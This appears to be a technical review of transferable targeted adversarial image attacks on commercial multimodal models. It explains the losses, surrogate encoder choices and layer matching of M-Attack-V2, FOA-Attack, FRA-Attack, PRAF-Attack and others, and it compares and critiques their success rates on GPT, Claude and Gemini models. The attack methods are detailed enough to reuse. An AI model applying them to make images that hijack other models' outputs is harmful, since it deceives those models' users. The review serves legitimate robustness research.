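With ten crops, the square of the average deviation is the sum of 100 products, divided by 100. Ten of the products multiply a deviation by itself and contribute σ² each. The other 90 multiply the deviations of two different crops and contribute at most ρ̄σ² each. If ρ̄ is 0.05, the sum is at most 10σ² + 4.5σ², and dividing by 100 gives a bound of 0.145σ². With 100 crops the bound is about 0.06σ², and it stays above 0.05σ² however many crops are used.

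The value 0.05 is only an illustration, since Zhao and colleagues do not report ρ̄, and the actual variance may have no such floor. They include the correlation term because all the crops come from one image, but μ already accounts for what those crops have in common. If the attack draws the crops independently and keeps the target fixed, the 90 mixed products average to zero, and the variance is exactly σ²/K, or 0.1σ² for ten crops.

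Averaging does make successive steps agree more. M-Attack-V2 raises the cosine similarity between them from almost zero to about 0.2. This is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. If all crop gradients had the same length and any two had a similarity of just 0.025, the averages of two separate sets of ten would have a similarity of

$$\frac{10\times0.025}{1+9\times0.025}\approx0.20.$$

So even nearly orthogonal gradients have a small part in common, and averaging brings it out.

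Adding crops helps less and less. In the optimisation curves, the attack converges clearly faster with ten crops than with one, and using 100 adds only a little more. Going from five crops to forty raised the success rate from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The gain in speed is clearer, as M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500 on three of the newer commercial models.

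Each of those steps takes more computation, though. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass through the encoder and a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. By the paper's formula, the standard setting of ten crops and two additional target pictures needs about 17 times as much computation per step as M-Attack with the same encoders. Graphics processors can handle many crops in parallel, so the difference in time is smaller. Using a version with only two crops, Zhao and colleagues measured 24.1 seconds per image, against 22.0 for M-Attack and 546 for SSA-CWA.

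### Auxiliary target images

The second change deals with the jumping aim. M-Attack-V2 uses crops that keep at least 90% of the target image, along with slight rotations and mirror images. For variety, it adds a few auxiliary images that resemble the target. Zhao and colleagues used two per target, choosing the closest matches in the COCO collection by CLIP features. If the target shows a cat on a sofa, the auxiliary images might show other cats on other sofas.

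Let L(a, b) measure how far apart two sets of features are. Each step then lowers

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(T_k(x_{\text{adv}})),y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathcal L\big(f(T_k(x_{\text{adv}})),y_p\big)\Big],$$

where x_adv is the altered image, T_k takes crop k, y₀ holds the features of the target, y_p holds those of auxiliary image p, and P is the number of auxiliary images. The weight λ is 0.3, so with two auxiliary images each counts 0.15 times as much as the target. The real target still dominates, but the altered image also has to move towards what similar pictures have in common.

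Zhao and colleagues support this with a theorem about drift, the average distance in feature space between the picture the attack is matching and the original target. Suppose M-Attack's crops change the target's pixels by c on average, the mild changes in M-Attack-V2 amount to c′, and the features move at most M times as far as the pixels. Then M-Attack's drift is at most Mc. For an auxiliary image whose features lie at an average distance d from the target's, the drift is at most Mc′ + d.

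If M is 2, c is 0.5, c′ is 0.05 and d is 0.3, M-Attack's limit is 1.0 and M-Attack-V2's is 0.4. If the auxiliary images match less closely and d is 1, the second limit rises to 1.1, above M-Attack's. Auxiliary images therefore lower the limit only if they are close matches. These are upper limits on drift, so a lower one does not guarantee less actual drift.

### Momentum

Many attacks use momentum, meaning each step follows a running average of the newest gradient and past ones. In M-Attack-V2, a gradient's weight falls by 10% with each step, leaving 35% after ten steps. Zhao and colleagues call this Patch Momentum because it helps when the crops are random. A pixel near a corner rarely falls inside a crop, but momentum lets the few gradients it receives affect many later steps.

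M-Attack-V2 also replaces the signed step with Adam, a standard training procedure that divides the running average at each pixel by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients. The signed rule moves every pixel in the crop by a full step, however unreliable its gradient. Adam moves a pixel nearly a full step if its gradient is steady but only a little if the gradient keeps changing sign, which helps when the gradients are noisy. Success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 46% with signed steps, 57% with signed steps and momentum, and 67% with Adam. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 90%, 87% and 97%.

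### Choosing encoders by how well they transfer

The last change is a new set of surrogate encoders. Zhao and colleagues began with ten encoders from CLIP, BLIP-2 and DINOv2, a family trained on images without captions. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on each encoder and measured how well these transferred to the other nine. The perturbations transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes. For example, those computed on a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches scored 0.53 on another CLIP encoder with the same patch size, but 0.37 and 0.27 on the two with 32-pixel patches.

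They then tested pairs with equal patch sizes on commercial models.

| Pair of encoders (ASR) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch size 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP, patch size 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| CLIP, patch size 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, patch size 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The difference on Claude is large and agrees with M-Attack's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where removing the patch-32 encoder cut success from 26% to 3%. A model may look robust only because it differs from the surrogates the attackers chose.

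Zhao and colleagues kept the patch-32 pair and added two more encoders, trying six combinations. All six scored at least 97% on GPT-4o, at least 90% on Gemini, and between 59% and 73% on Claude. The final set, which adds one CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches and one with 14-pixel patches, scored 99% on GPT-4o, 97% on Gemini and 67% on Claude. They say the chosen encoders also concentrate their attention on the main object, while the rejected ones spread it over the background, but they show this only with example pictures.

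Choosing encoders this way makes the distinction between a transfer attack and one that learns from the victim less clear. The attack never uses a victim's answers to rework an image, but its encoders were chosen using answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Its results on those three models therefore probably overstate somewhat how well it transfers. The models that Zhao and colleagues added in October, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not used in the selection, so they provide a fairer test.

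The October tests also suggest that the set relied too heavily on CLIP. Adding a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, raised the success rate from 60 to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61 to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76 to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. A pair of DINOv2 encoders had been nearly useless against Claude, so an encoder's performance on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to a varied set.

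### How much each change contributes

In the February version, Zhao and colleagues removed the components one at a time while keeping the new encoders. The last two columns give the share of images for which at least half the target's keywords matched.

| Version | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | KMR (0.5), Gemini | KMR (0.5), Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 67% | 72% | 32% |
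| Without crop averaging | 92% | 66% | 70% | 35% |
| Without auxiliary images | 93% | 62% | 68% | 22% |
| Without either | 93% | 62% | 62% | 31% |
| Without momentum | 96% | 66% | 71% | 32% |

They conclude that crop averaging and auxiliary images are the main sources of the improvement, and that momentum is a useful extra. The table only weakly supports this. Each test used 100 images, so a difference of five points is five images, and on Claude a rate of 67% has a standard error of nearly five points. Removing both components lowered ASR no more than removing the auxiliary images alone. Even more oddly, the keyword scores on Claude fell by ten points without the auxiliary images but by only one point without either component.

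In the October results, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 58%, 72% and 76% in three separate tables, all at the standard budget and with what appear to be the same settings. On GPT-6 Astra it was 60%, 68% and 69%. Some variation is expected because the crops are random and commercial models can answer the same question differently each time. The variation between these tables is larger than any ASR difference in the component table.

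Most of the progress on Claude 3.7 probably came from the new encoders and from Adam. With extended thinking on, the original M-Attack succeeded on 35% of images, according to Li and colleagues, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 62% without crop averaging or auxiliary images and 67% with both. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate tests. Crop averaging may matter more on the GPT-6 models, where the gap between the two attacks is large. On GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack succeeded on 24% of images and M-Attack-V2 on 76%. But using more crops brought a modest gain on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the results on Luna followed no clear trend.

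## FOA-Attack and later attacks: matching patches as well as the whole image

M-Attack compares only the two images' summary tokens, which may barely reflect a small detail such as the basil on the spaghetti. Jia and colleagues released FOA-Attack (short for feature optimal alignment) in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. It compares the patch tokens as well as the summary tokens. It keeps M-Attack's random crops, three CLIP encoders, 300 signed steps and budget of 16, so the two attacks differ mainly in the features they match at each step.

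### Reducing the patches to a few cluster centres

For the whole image, FOA-Attack uses the usual loss, one minus the cosine similarity of the two summary tokens. The patches are harder to compare. An encoder with 14-pixel patches produces 256 patch tokens for a 224-by-224-pixel image, and many of them are nearly the same, such as those for adjacent patches of sky. Comparing each patch with the one in the same place in the target would also make little sense, because the boats in the harbour may not be in the same position as the spaghetti on the plate.

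FOA-Attack therefore groups the tokens of each image by k-means clustering, which starts with n centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attack uses three centres, or five on a second attempt. For the harbour, the three centres might represent sky, water and boats.

### Pairing the centres by optimal transport

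The attack then has to decide which centre in the altered image should move towards which centre in the target. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from several depots to several customers as cheaply as possible. Here each centre in the altered image sends out a mass of 1/n, each centre in the target receives 1/n, and the cost of sending mass from centre a to centre b is one minus their cosine similarity, written C_ab. The plan π states how much goes from each a to each b, and the patch loss is the total cost:

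$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab}.$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan by alternating between two sets of scaling factors, u and v:

$$u_a=\frac{1/n}{\sum_b e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,v_b},\qquad v_b=\frac{1/n}{\sum_a e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,u_a},\qquad \pi_{ab}=u_a\,e^{-C_{ab}/\lambda}\,v_b.$$

The factors u adjust how much each altered-image centre sends out, and the factors v adjust how much each target centre receives. Correcting the amounts sent slightly disturbs the amounts received, and vice versa, so the algorithm repeats the two updates.

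Suppose that each image has just two centres, with these costs partway through the attack:

| Cost | Spaghetti | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Water | 0.7 | 0.3 |

FOA-Attack sets λ to 0.1, so the exponentials are about 0.135 and 0.0003 for the boats and 0.0009 and 0.050 for the water. If both values of v start at 1, the first update gives u = 3.69 and 9.86, and the next gives v = 0.985 and 1.016. The plan now sends 0.491 from boats to spaghetti and 0.499 from water to tablecloth, with a loss of 0.255. After many more rounds, each cheap pairing gets about 0.497 and each expensive one about 0.003. The loss is then

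$$0.497\times0.2+0.497\times0.3+0.003\times0.8+0.003\times0.7\approx0.253.$$

The next gradient step mostly makes the boats' features more like spaghetti and the water's more like tablecloth, because the other two pairings have almost no weight. The parameter λ controls how strongly the plan concentrates weight on the pairings with the most similar features. With λ = 1, these pairings would get only 0.311 each and the loss would be 0.439, so the boats' features would also move noticeably towards the tablecloth's.

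Jia and colleagues state the problem with masses of 1, which would double the loss when there are two centres. They solve it with masses of 1/n instead. This makes the loss an average over centres, so using more centres does not by itself give the patches more influence.

The full loss for one encoder is the summary-token loss plus 0.2 times the patch loss. If the summary tokens in the example have a similarity of 0.6, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.253, or about 0.45. The patches contribute about a ninth of that.

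### Weighting the encoders

M-Attack gives its three encoders equal weight. Jia and colleagues worry that the attack will then make quick progress on whichever encoder is easiest to fool and neglect the others. At each step they divide an encoder's current loss by its previous loss, which gives a ratio S_i, and set the weights by

$$W_i=m\,\frac{e^{S_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{S_j/T}},$$

where m is the number of encoders and T is a temperature, set to 1. An encoder whose loss falls slowly has a ratio near 1 and gets more weight.

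In practice the weights hardly vary. If the three losses fall by 10%, 2% and 0% in one step, the weights are 0.94, 1.02 and 1.04. The crops also change at every step, so some of the movement in each loss probably comes from an easier or harder crop rather than from progress on that encoder.

### How much of the gain comes from matching patches

Jia and colleagues tested the attack's components on 100 images. They count an image as a success if the judge's score exceeds 0.5, which is stricter than the usual 0.3 and roughly requires the two descriptions to share a main subject. The attack tries three centres and, if that fails, starts again with five. The table combines these tests with their tests of further attempts.

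| Version | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude 3.5 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% | 90 |
| FOA-Attack, three centres only | 76% | 12% | 113 |
| FOA-Attack, three then five (standard) | 81% | 16% | 217 |
| Three, five, then eight | 83% | 17% | 315 |
| Three, five, eight, then ten | 84% | 18% | 410 |
| Standard, without patch matching | 76% | 12% | – |
| Standard, without summary-token matching | 78% | 14% | – |
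| Standard, without encoder weighting | 79% | 13% | – |

The FOA-Attack paper concludes that matching patches is essential, because removing it lowers the score on GPT-4o by five points, more than removing any other component. But a single attempt with three centres also scores 76% and 12%, the same as the version that matches no patches. The five points may therefore come largely from the second attempt. M-Attack gets only one attempt in this comparison, and since its crops are random, a second might well have succeeded on some of the images where the first failed. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of attempts.

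The paper does not explain how the attacker learns that an attempt has failed. If the attacker learns it from the commercial model's response, the method is no longer purely a transfer attack.

Patch matching carries useful information, since the attack still reaches 78% on GPT-4o when it ignores the summary token. The table doesn't show how much the patches add to the summary token. Later tests suggest that FOA-Attack's advantage over M-Attack is modest. Jia and colleagues measured a lead of 15 points on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, but *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead of only 3 points with the same number of images. It also reports that FOA-Attack takes 245 seconds per image and M-Attack takes 105.

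### Patches that have no good match

Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the mass, even from a centre that resembles nothing in the target. Suppose the costs for the boats are still 0.2 and 0.8, but the costs for the water are 0.9 and 0.95. The plan still sends nearly all of the water's mass to the tablecloth, and that one poor pairing accounts for about three quarters of the loss. Much of the optimization therefore goes into strengthening a resemblance that hardly exists, and any progress may depend on a quirk of the surrogate.

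IAU-FOA, the October 2026 successor to FOA-Attack by Jia and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. It replaces the fixed masses with a penalty for departing from them, and this penalty is strong for centres with a reliable match and weak for the rest. In the example, the boats would still move towards the spaghetti, but the water could transfer less than its full mass.

IAU-FOA is also designed to make the perturbation work under different lighting. At each step it makes several brighter and darker copies of the altered image, scales their red, green and blue channels separately to imitate a camera's white balance, and averages the gradients over the copies. The reasoning is the same as for random crops. Random colour changes could not replace cropping in M-Attack, but they may still help when added to it.

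The new version, IAU-FOA, also reverses the encoder weighting. FOA-Attack gives more weight to encoders on which progress is slow, whereas IAU-FOA gives more to those on which similarity to the target has just risen most. Jia and colleagues present both rules as improvements on equal weights. The choice between them may not matter much, because FOA-Attack's weights vary so little.

PRAF-Attack, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares each patch with the patch in the same position in the target instead of using transport. It then filters the patches, keeping only the 60% that already match best. Without the filter, success averaged over five models fell from 81.4% to 76.2%. The method takes much less computation than transport, and only 4 seconds longer per image than M-Attack. Unlike FOA-Attack's centres, its comparisons depend on position, which somewhat favours reproducing the target's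 layout as well as its content.

### Frequencies in place of clusters

A cluster centre is an average, and averaging removes much of the detail that patch matching was supposed to add. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, make this objection to FOA-Attack and propose FRA-Attack, which matches differences between patches. It applies the discrete cosine transform, the mathematics behind JPEG compression, to the sequence of patch tokens:

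$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{P-1}e_n\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{P}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right],$$

where e_n is the token of patch n and P is the number of patches. F₀ is simply the sum of all the tokens. A component with a high k is large when the tokens change quickly from one to the next. Four identical tokens contribute only to F₀, while four that alternate between two opposite values contribute mostly to F₃.

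FRA-Attack discards the low-frequency components, picks the strongest high-frequency ones in each image, and pairs them by the same Sinkhorn procedure as FOA-Attack. The transform always gives the same result for the same image, whereas k-means can produce different centres depending on where it starts. One weakness is that the tokens form a single sequence, row after row. If the picture has 14 patches per row, each patch comes 14 places after the one directly above it, so high frequency in the sequence doesn't exactly match fine detail in the picture.

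FRA-Attack also filters the gradient, but this filter does the opposite, keeping low frequencies and weakening high ones. It transforms the pixel gradient into frequency components, multiplies each by (1 − d)^1.5, and transforms the result back. The distance d runs from 0 for a uniform change across the picture to 1 for the finest possible pattern. A component at d = 0.5 keeps 35% of its strength, and one at 0.9 keeps 3%. This does not conflict with the feature filter, which selects the features to match, because the gradient filter only affects which pixel changes are made to match them. According to Yuan and colleagues, the finest pixel patterns in a gradient are mostly specific to the surrogate and contribute little to transfer.

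| Version of FRA-Attack (ASR) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

Each part adds five or six points on GPT-5.4 and somewhat less on Claude. On Gemini the attack does slightly better without the filter, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

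Momentum had a larger effect than either. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the average over the three models fell from 60% to 38%. Momentum mattered far less in M-Attack-V2, perhaps because averaging over crops had already removed much of the noise.

### Starting from a coarse target

PRAF-Attack also changes the target over time. It first shrinks the target image to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it again, so that every block of 4 by 4 pixels has a single colour. It then switches to a version made from 112 by 112 pixels, and finally to the original at 224 by 224. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that uses the full detail from the start fits textures that affect only the surrogate. With a coarse target, it has to match the main shapes and colours first.

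The gain from the coarse stages is fairly small. Without them, average success fell from 81.4% to 77.6%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell by one point.

### Matching inside the encoder

Every attack so far has matched only the output of the encoder's last layer. Earlier layers also hold information about the image, from edges and textures near the start to whole objects near the end. Two encoders whose last layers differ may have more in common in their earlier layers, so a perturbation that also matches the target there might transfer better.

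PRAF-Attack chooses its layers with a test on the clean image. For each layer, it computes a gradient, which shows how the pixels would have to change to make the average patch token more like the target's. It ranks the layers by how well this gradient agrees with the one for the final summary tokens. It keeps the layers ranked first, third and fifth, since neighbouring layers tend to duplicate one another, and matches both the summary token and the filtered patches in those layers.

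This made far more difference than the coarse stages or the patch filter. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues' tests on 100 image pairs. The average also includes two open models.

| Version of PRAF-Attack (ASR) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 69% | 76% | 76% | 81.4% |
| Without coarse stages | 68% | 70% | 69% | 77.6% |
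| Without patch filtering | 64% | 73% | 68% | 76.2% |
| Without layer selection | 36% | 51% | 60% | 62.8% |

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect with layers fixed in advance. Their attack uses Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from a target text, then matches the altered image to both the text and the pictures. In a CLIP encoder with 12 layers, it also matches the summary token and the average of all the patch tokens at layers 7, 9 and 11. Averaging avoids the need to pair patches, but loses most of what distinguishes one part of the picture from another. A further term compares the summary token at each of these layers with the text encoder's features at a similar depth.

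| What SGHA-Attack matches (targeted ASR) | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text only | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Text and generated pictures, last layer | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| The same, with intermediate image layers | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| The same, with intermediate text features | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The intermediate image layers add 30 points on LLaVA at a budget of only 8. The text features add almost nothing once those layers are included.

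This setting is easier than attacking a commercial model. The paper lists separate layer choices for three encoder sizes, which correspond to the encoders in the three victim models, so the surrogate was probably the victim's own encoder or something very close to it. Matching intermediate layers should help most when the two encoders are that similar. The PRAF-Attack results are better evidence that the idea also works on models with unknown encoders.

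### Matching after the encoder

Cao and colleagues instead match the projector's output. Their attack, IPGA, uses a Q-Former that has finished only the first part of its training, so it has learned to relate images to text but has not yet been adapted to a particular language model. They reason that this makes its features less specific to one system.

IPGA reuses the three tasks from that training. In the harbour example, it makes the closest of the Q-Former's 32 outputs more similar to the text "a plate of spaghetti". It also raises the probability that the Q-Former's text part generates those words, and the probability that a classifier labels the image and text as a match. IPGA adds these three losses to a comparison at the encoder, which gets three quarters of the weight. Generating the target text contributed the most of the three tasks.

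The projector seems to help mainly against models that have a similar one. On BLIP-2, which uses a Q-Former, IPGA succeeded on 87.4% of images and the best earlier attack on 74.5%. On LLaVA, which has a simple learned projector, the rates were 51.9% and 49.5%. The surrogate contained the same vision encoder as the victim in all these tests.

With 32 separate outputs, an attacker can also change one detail and leave the rest of the picture as it was. In a variant called IPGA-R, the three outputs closest to the target text can change freely, while the loss penalises changes to the other 29. Cao and colleagues tested this by asking each model one question about the altered detail and one about something else in the picture. On BLIP-2, the penalty raised accuracy on the unrelated question from 80.6% to 85.2% without reducing success on the targeted one. On LLaVA, accuracy rose by two points and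 success fell by about one point.

### Several references, or contrasting ones

A single target picture shows its subject in one pose, from one angle and against one background, so M-Attack-V2 adds similar photographs. SGHA-Attack uses the five generated pictures that best fit the target text. SGHA-Attack gives more weight to pictures with a higher CLIP similarity to the text, but its temperature of 5 makes the weights nearly equal. If the similarities ranged evenly from 0.27 to 0.35, every weight would be within 1% of 0.2.

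Most of the large gain in the table above from adding five pictures to the text comes from using a picture at all. Wang and colleagues also ran AttackVLM with one generated picture, which succeeded on 72.1% of images with UniDiffuser, 82.8% with BLIP-2 and 61.0% with LLaVA. Using five pictures and the text together raises those rates by 11, 0.5 and 5 points.

An attack can also use some references as negative examples. It can pull the altered image's features towards several pictures of spaghetti and push them away from pictures of harbours, so that the features don't end up halfway between the two. IPGA does something similar with text by penalising resemblance to a description of the clean image. When Cao and colleagues removed that penalty from the projector losses, the answers became less similar to the target text.

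### Other kinds of surrogate

CLIP encoders learn from captions, so they may share blind spots that no choice of loss can remove. MPCAttack, another attack from 2026, therefore combines models that learned in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, who used the same models for PRAF-Attack, these are three CLIP encoders, a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3-1B. The last two also improved M-Attack-V2 in the October tests. MPCAttack combines the models' features with a contrastive loss, matches only the last layer and does not crop the target.

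The number of surrogates also matters a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues replaced FRA-Attack's three CLIP encoders with one, success fell from about 45% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 77% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 51% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. None of the changes they tested to the loss had nearly as large an effect.

PRAF-Attack uses five surrogates and FOA-Attack normally uses three, so part of PRAF-Attack's lead may come from the two extra models. But on GPT-5.4, MPCAttack succeeded on 38% of images with the same five surrogates, and PRAF-Attack succeeded on 36% without its layer selection. Matching intermediate layers therefore seems to account for most of the lead, at least on that model.

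## Success rates on commercial models from 2025 to late 2026

Between 2025 and late 2026, some commercial models became harder to attack and others became easier. M-Attack's success rate fell from 87% on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 28 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 18% to 85% on Anthropic's Claude models. These figures use the standard budget of 16 levels and a judge threshold of 0.3. Many papers use a threshold of 0.5, which gives much lower success rates for the same attacks.

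### The 2025 baseline

FOA-Attack's results from May 2025 are for models that are now old, but later tests have largely copied its set-up. Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs from a 2017 attack competition with 1,000 target photographs from COCO and gave each model the prompt "Describe this image." An attack counted as successful if the judge's score exceeded 0.5.

| Attack (ASR, threshold 0.5) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
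|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 8.2% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| M-Attack | 60.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 75.1% | 77.3% | 53.4% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

On these figures Claude looked by far the most robust of the three families.

### The 2026 tests

A year later, the order had reversed. Yuan and colleagues used the same prompt and threshold, 1,000 pairs from the same two collections, and GPT-4o as the judge.

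| Attack (ASR, threshold 0.5) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 24.0% | 23.4% | 26.8% | 42.1% | 49.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 30.9% | 27.3% | 30.9% | 49.2% | 51.3% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 41.2% | 37.9% | 47.5% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 46.9% | 44.5% | 50.8% | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Yuan and colleagues used a reduced form of M-Attack-V2 in this comparison. They removed its auxiliary images so that every attack worked from a single target image, and replaced its four encoders with M-Attack's three. FRA-Attack's lead over the full version may therefore be smaller than reported.

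In their evaluation of PRAF-Attack, Wang and colleagues tested older and newer models with the same 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack's success rate was 68.1% on GPT-4o and 23.0% on GPT-5.4. It also fell from 44.2% on Gemini 2.5 to 27.9% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 44.2% on Claude 4.6 to 52.7% on Claude 4.7. The other four strong attacks in the comparison also did better on the newer Claude, by 5 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating a model does not guarantee that it becomes more robust.

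The October 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues covers the newest models. It used 100 image pairs, M-Attack's evaluation protocol with its threshold of 0.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. The GPT-6 and Claude models ran at low reasoning effort.

| Attack (ASR, threshold 0.3) | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
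| AnyAttack | 22% | 28% | 19% | 34% | 49% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 24% | 40% | 40% | 88% | 95% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 22% | 44% | 45% | 92% | 97% | 87% |
| MPCAttack | 49% | 48% | 38% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 76% | 60% | 61% | 95% | 98% | 97% |

MPCAttack has an advantage in this table because its surrogates include two models outside the CLIP family. When Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the same surrogates, it beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models and roughly tied with it on the rest.

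Many of these successes are partial. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of images against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the model's answer contained all of the target's keywords for only 48%. Against GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 20%.

### Why GPT models resist more and Claude models less

M-Attack is useful for comparing results over time because its design has not changed since March 2025. Changes in its success rate therefore mostly reflect changes in the models or the test. All figures below use a threshold of 0.3.

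| Model | M-Attack ASR | Image pairs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 93–98% | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1,000 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 | 17.9% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 | 23.8% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
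| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75.5% | 1,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 1,000 | Zhao and colleagues |

Attack success rates on the GPT models did not fall at first, but they dropped sharply between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o judged the answers of both models. The success rate on Claude rose at some point between versions 3.7 and 4.6, while the rate on Gemini has changed little.

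The companies keep their vision encoders secret, so any explanation is conjecture. The most plausible is that M-Attack works well when its surrogates resemble the victim's encoder, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their encoders. Jia and colleagues ran AttackVLM with one encoder at a time, which gives a rough idea of which surrogate each older model resembled. Against Claude 3.7, AttackVLM succeeded on 7.3% of images with the encoder that has 32-pixel patches and on about 1% or less with each of the other two. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 5.3% with the 32-pixel encoder and 39.7% with the one trained on LAION, which has 14-pixel patches. The Claude 3.7 result agrees with the later finding that a pair of 32-pixel encoders was far better than any other pair against that model.

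If so, only one of M-Attack's three surrogates helped much against the early Claude models. A new Claude encoder closer to the other two would have made the same attack more effective. Repeating the patch-size test on a recent Claude model would check this, but Zhao and colleagues ran it only on Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Their AttackVLM results on Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't help, because that attack scored 1 or 2% with every encoder.

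The evidence suggests that the GPT models' encoder has become less like CLIP. Surrogates from outside the CLIP family help against the GPT-6 models, and matching intermediate layers helps a great deal against GPT-5.4. OpenAI may also have trained its models on altered images or begun to filter its inputs, which could have much the same effect on test results. The resistance is only partial. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 60.8% of images with GPT-5.4, not far below M-Attack's 68.1% on GPT-4o.

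Better reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since it has made little difference in any of the tests. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded on 81% with GPT-o3, 57% with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16% with that of Claude 3.7. The last two figures are close to those for the versions without reasoning. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching on reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues set GPT-5 to low, medium and high reasoning effort, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images, respectively.

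This makes sense if the encoder has replaced the harbour's features with those of spaghetti before the reasoning starts. GPT-o3 can also zoom in on parts of an image. In one published example, it marked the centre as uncertain and inspected it, but its final answer was still close to the target image.

### What the threshold, judge and prompt change

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of attack. Jia and colleagues scored the same answers at five thresholds.

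| ASR on GPT-4o | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 86.8% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 23.6% | 4.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 94.8% | 75.1% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 11.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises M-Attack's success rate by 26 points. FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack is smaller than that at every threshold, including 8 points at 0.3 and 19 at 0.7. The rates at 0.9 are hard to interpret without knowing how often two accurate descriptions of the same photograph would score that high.

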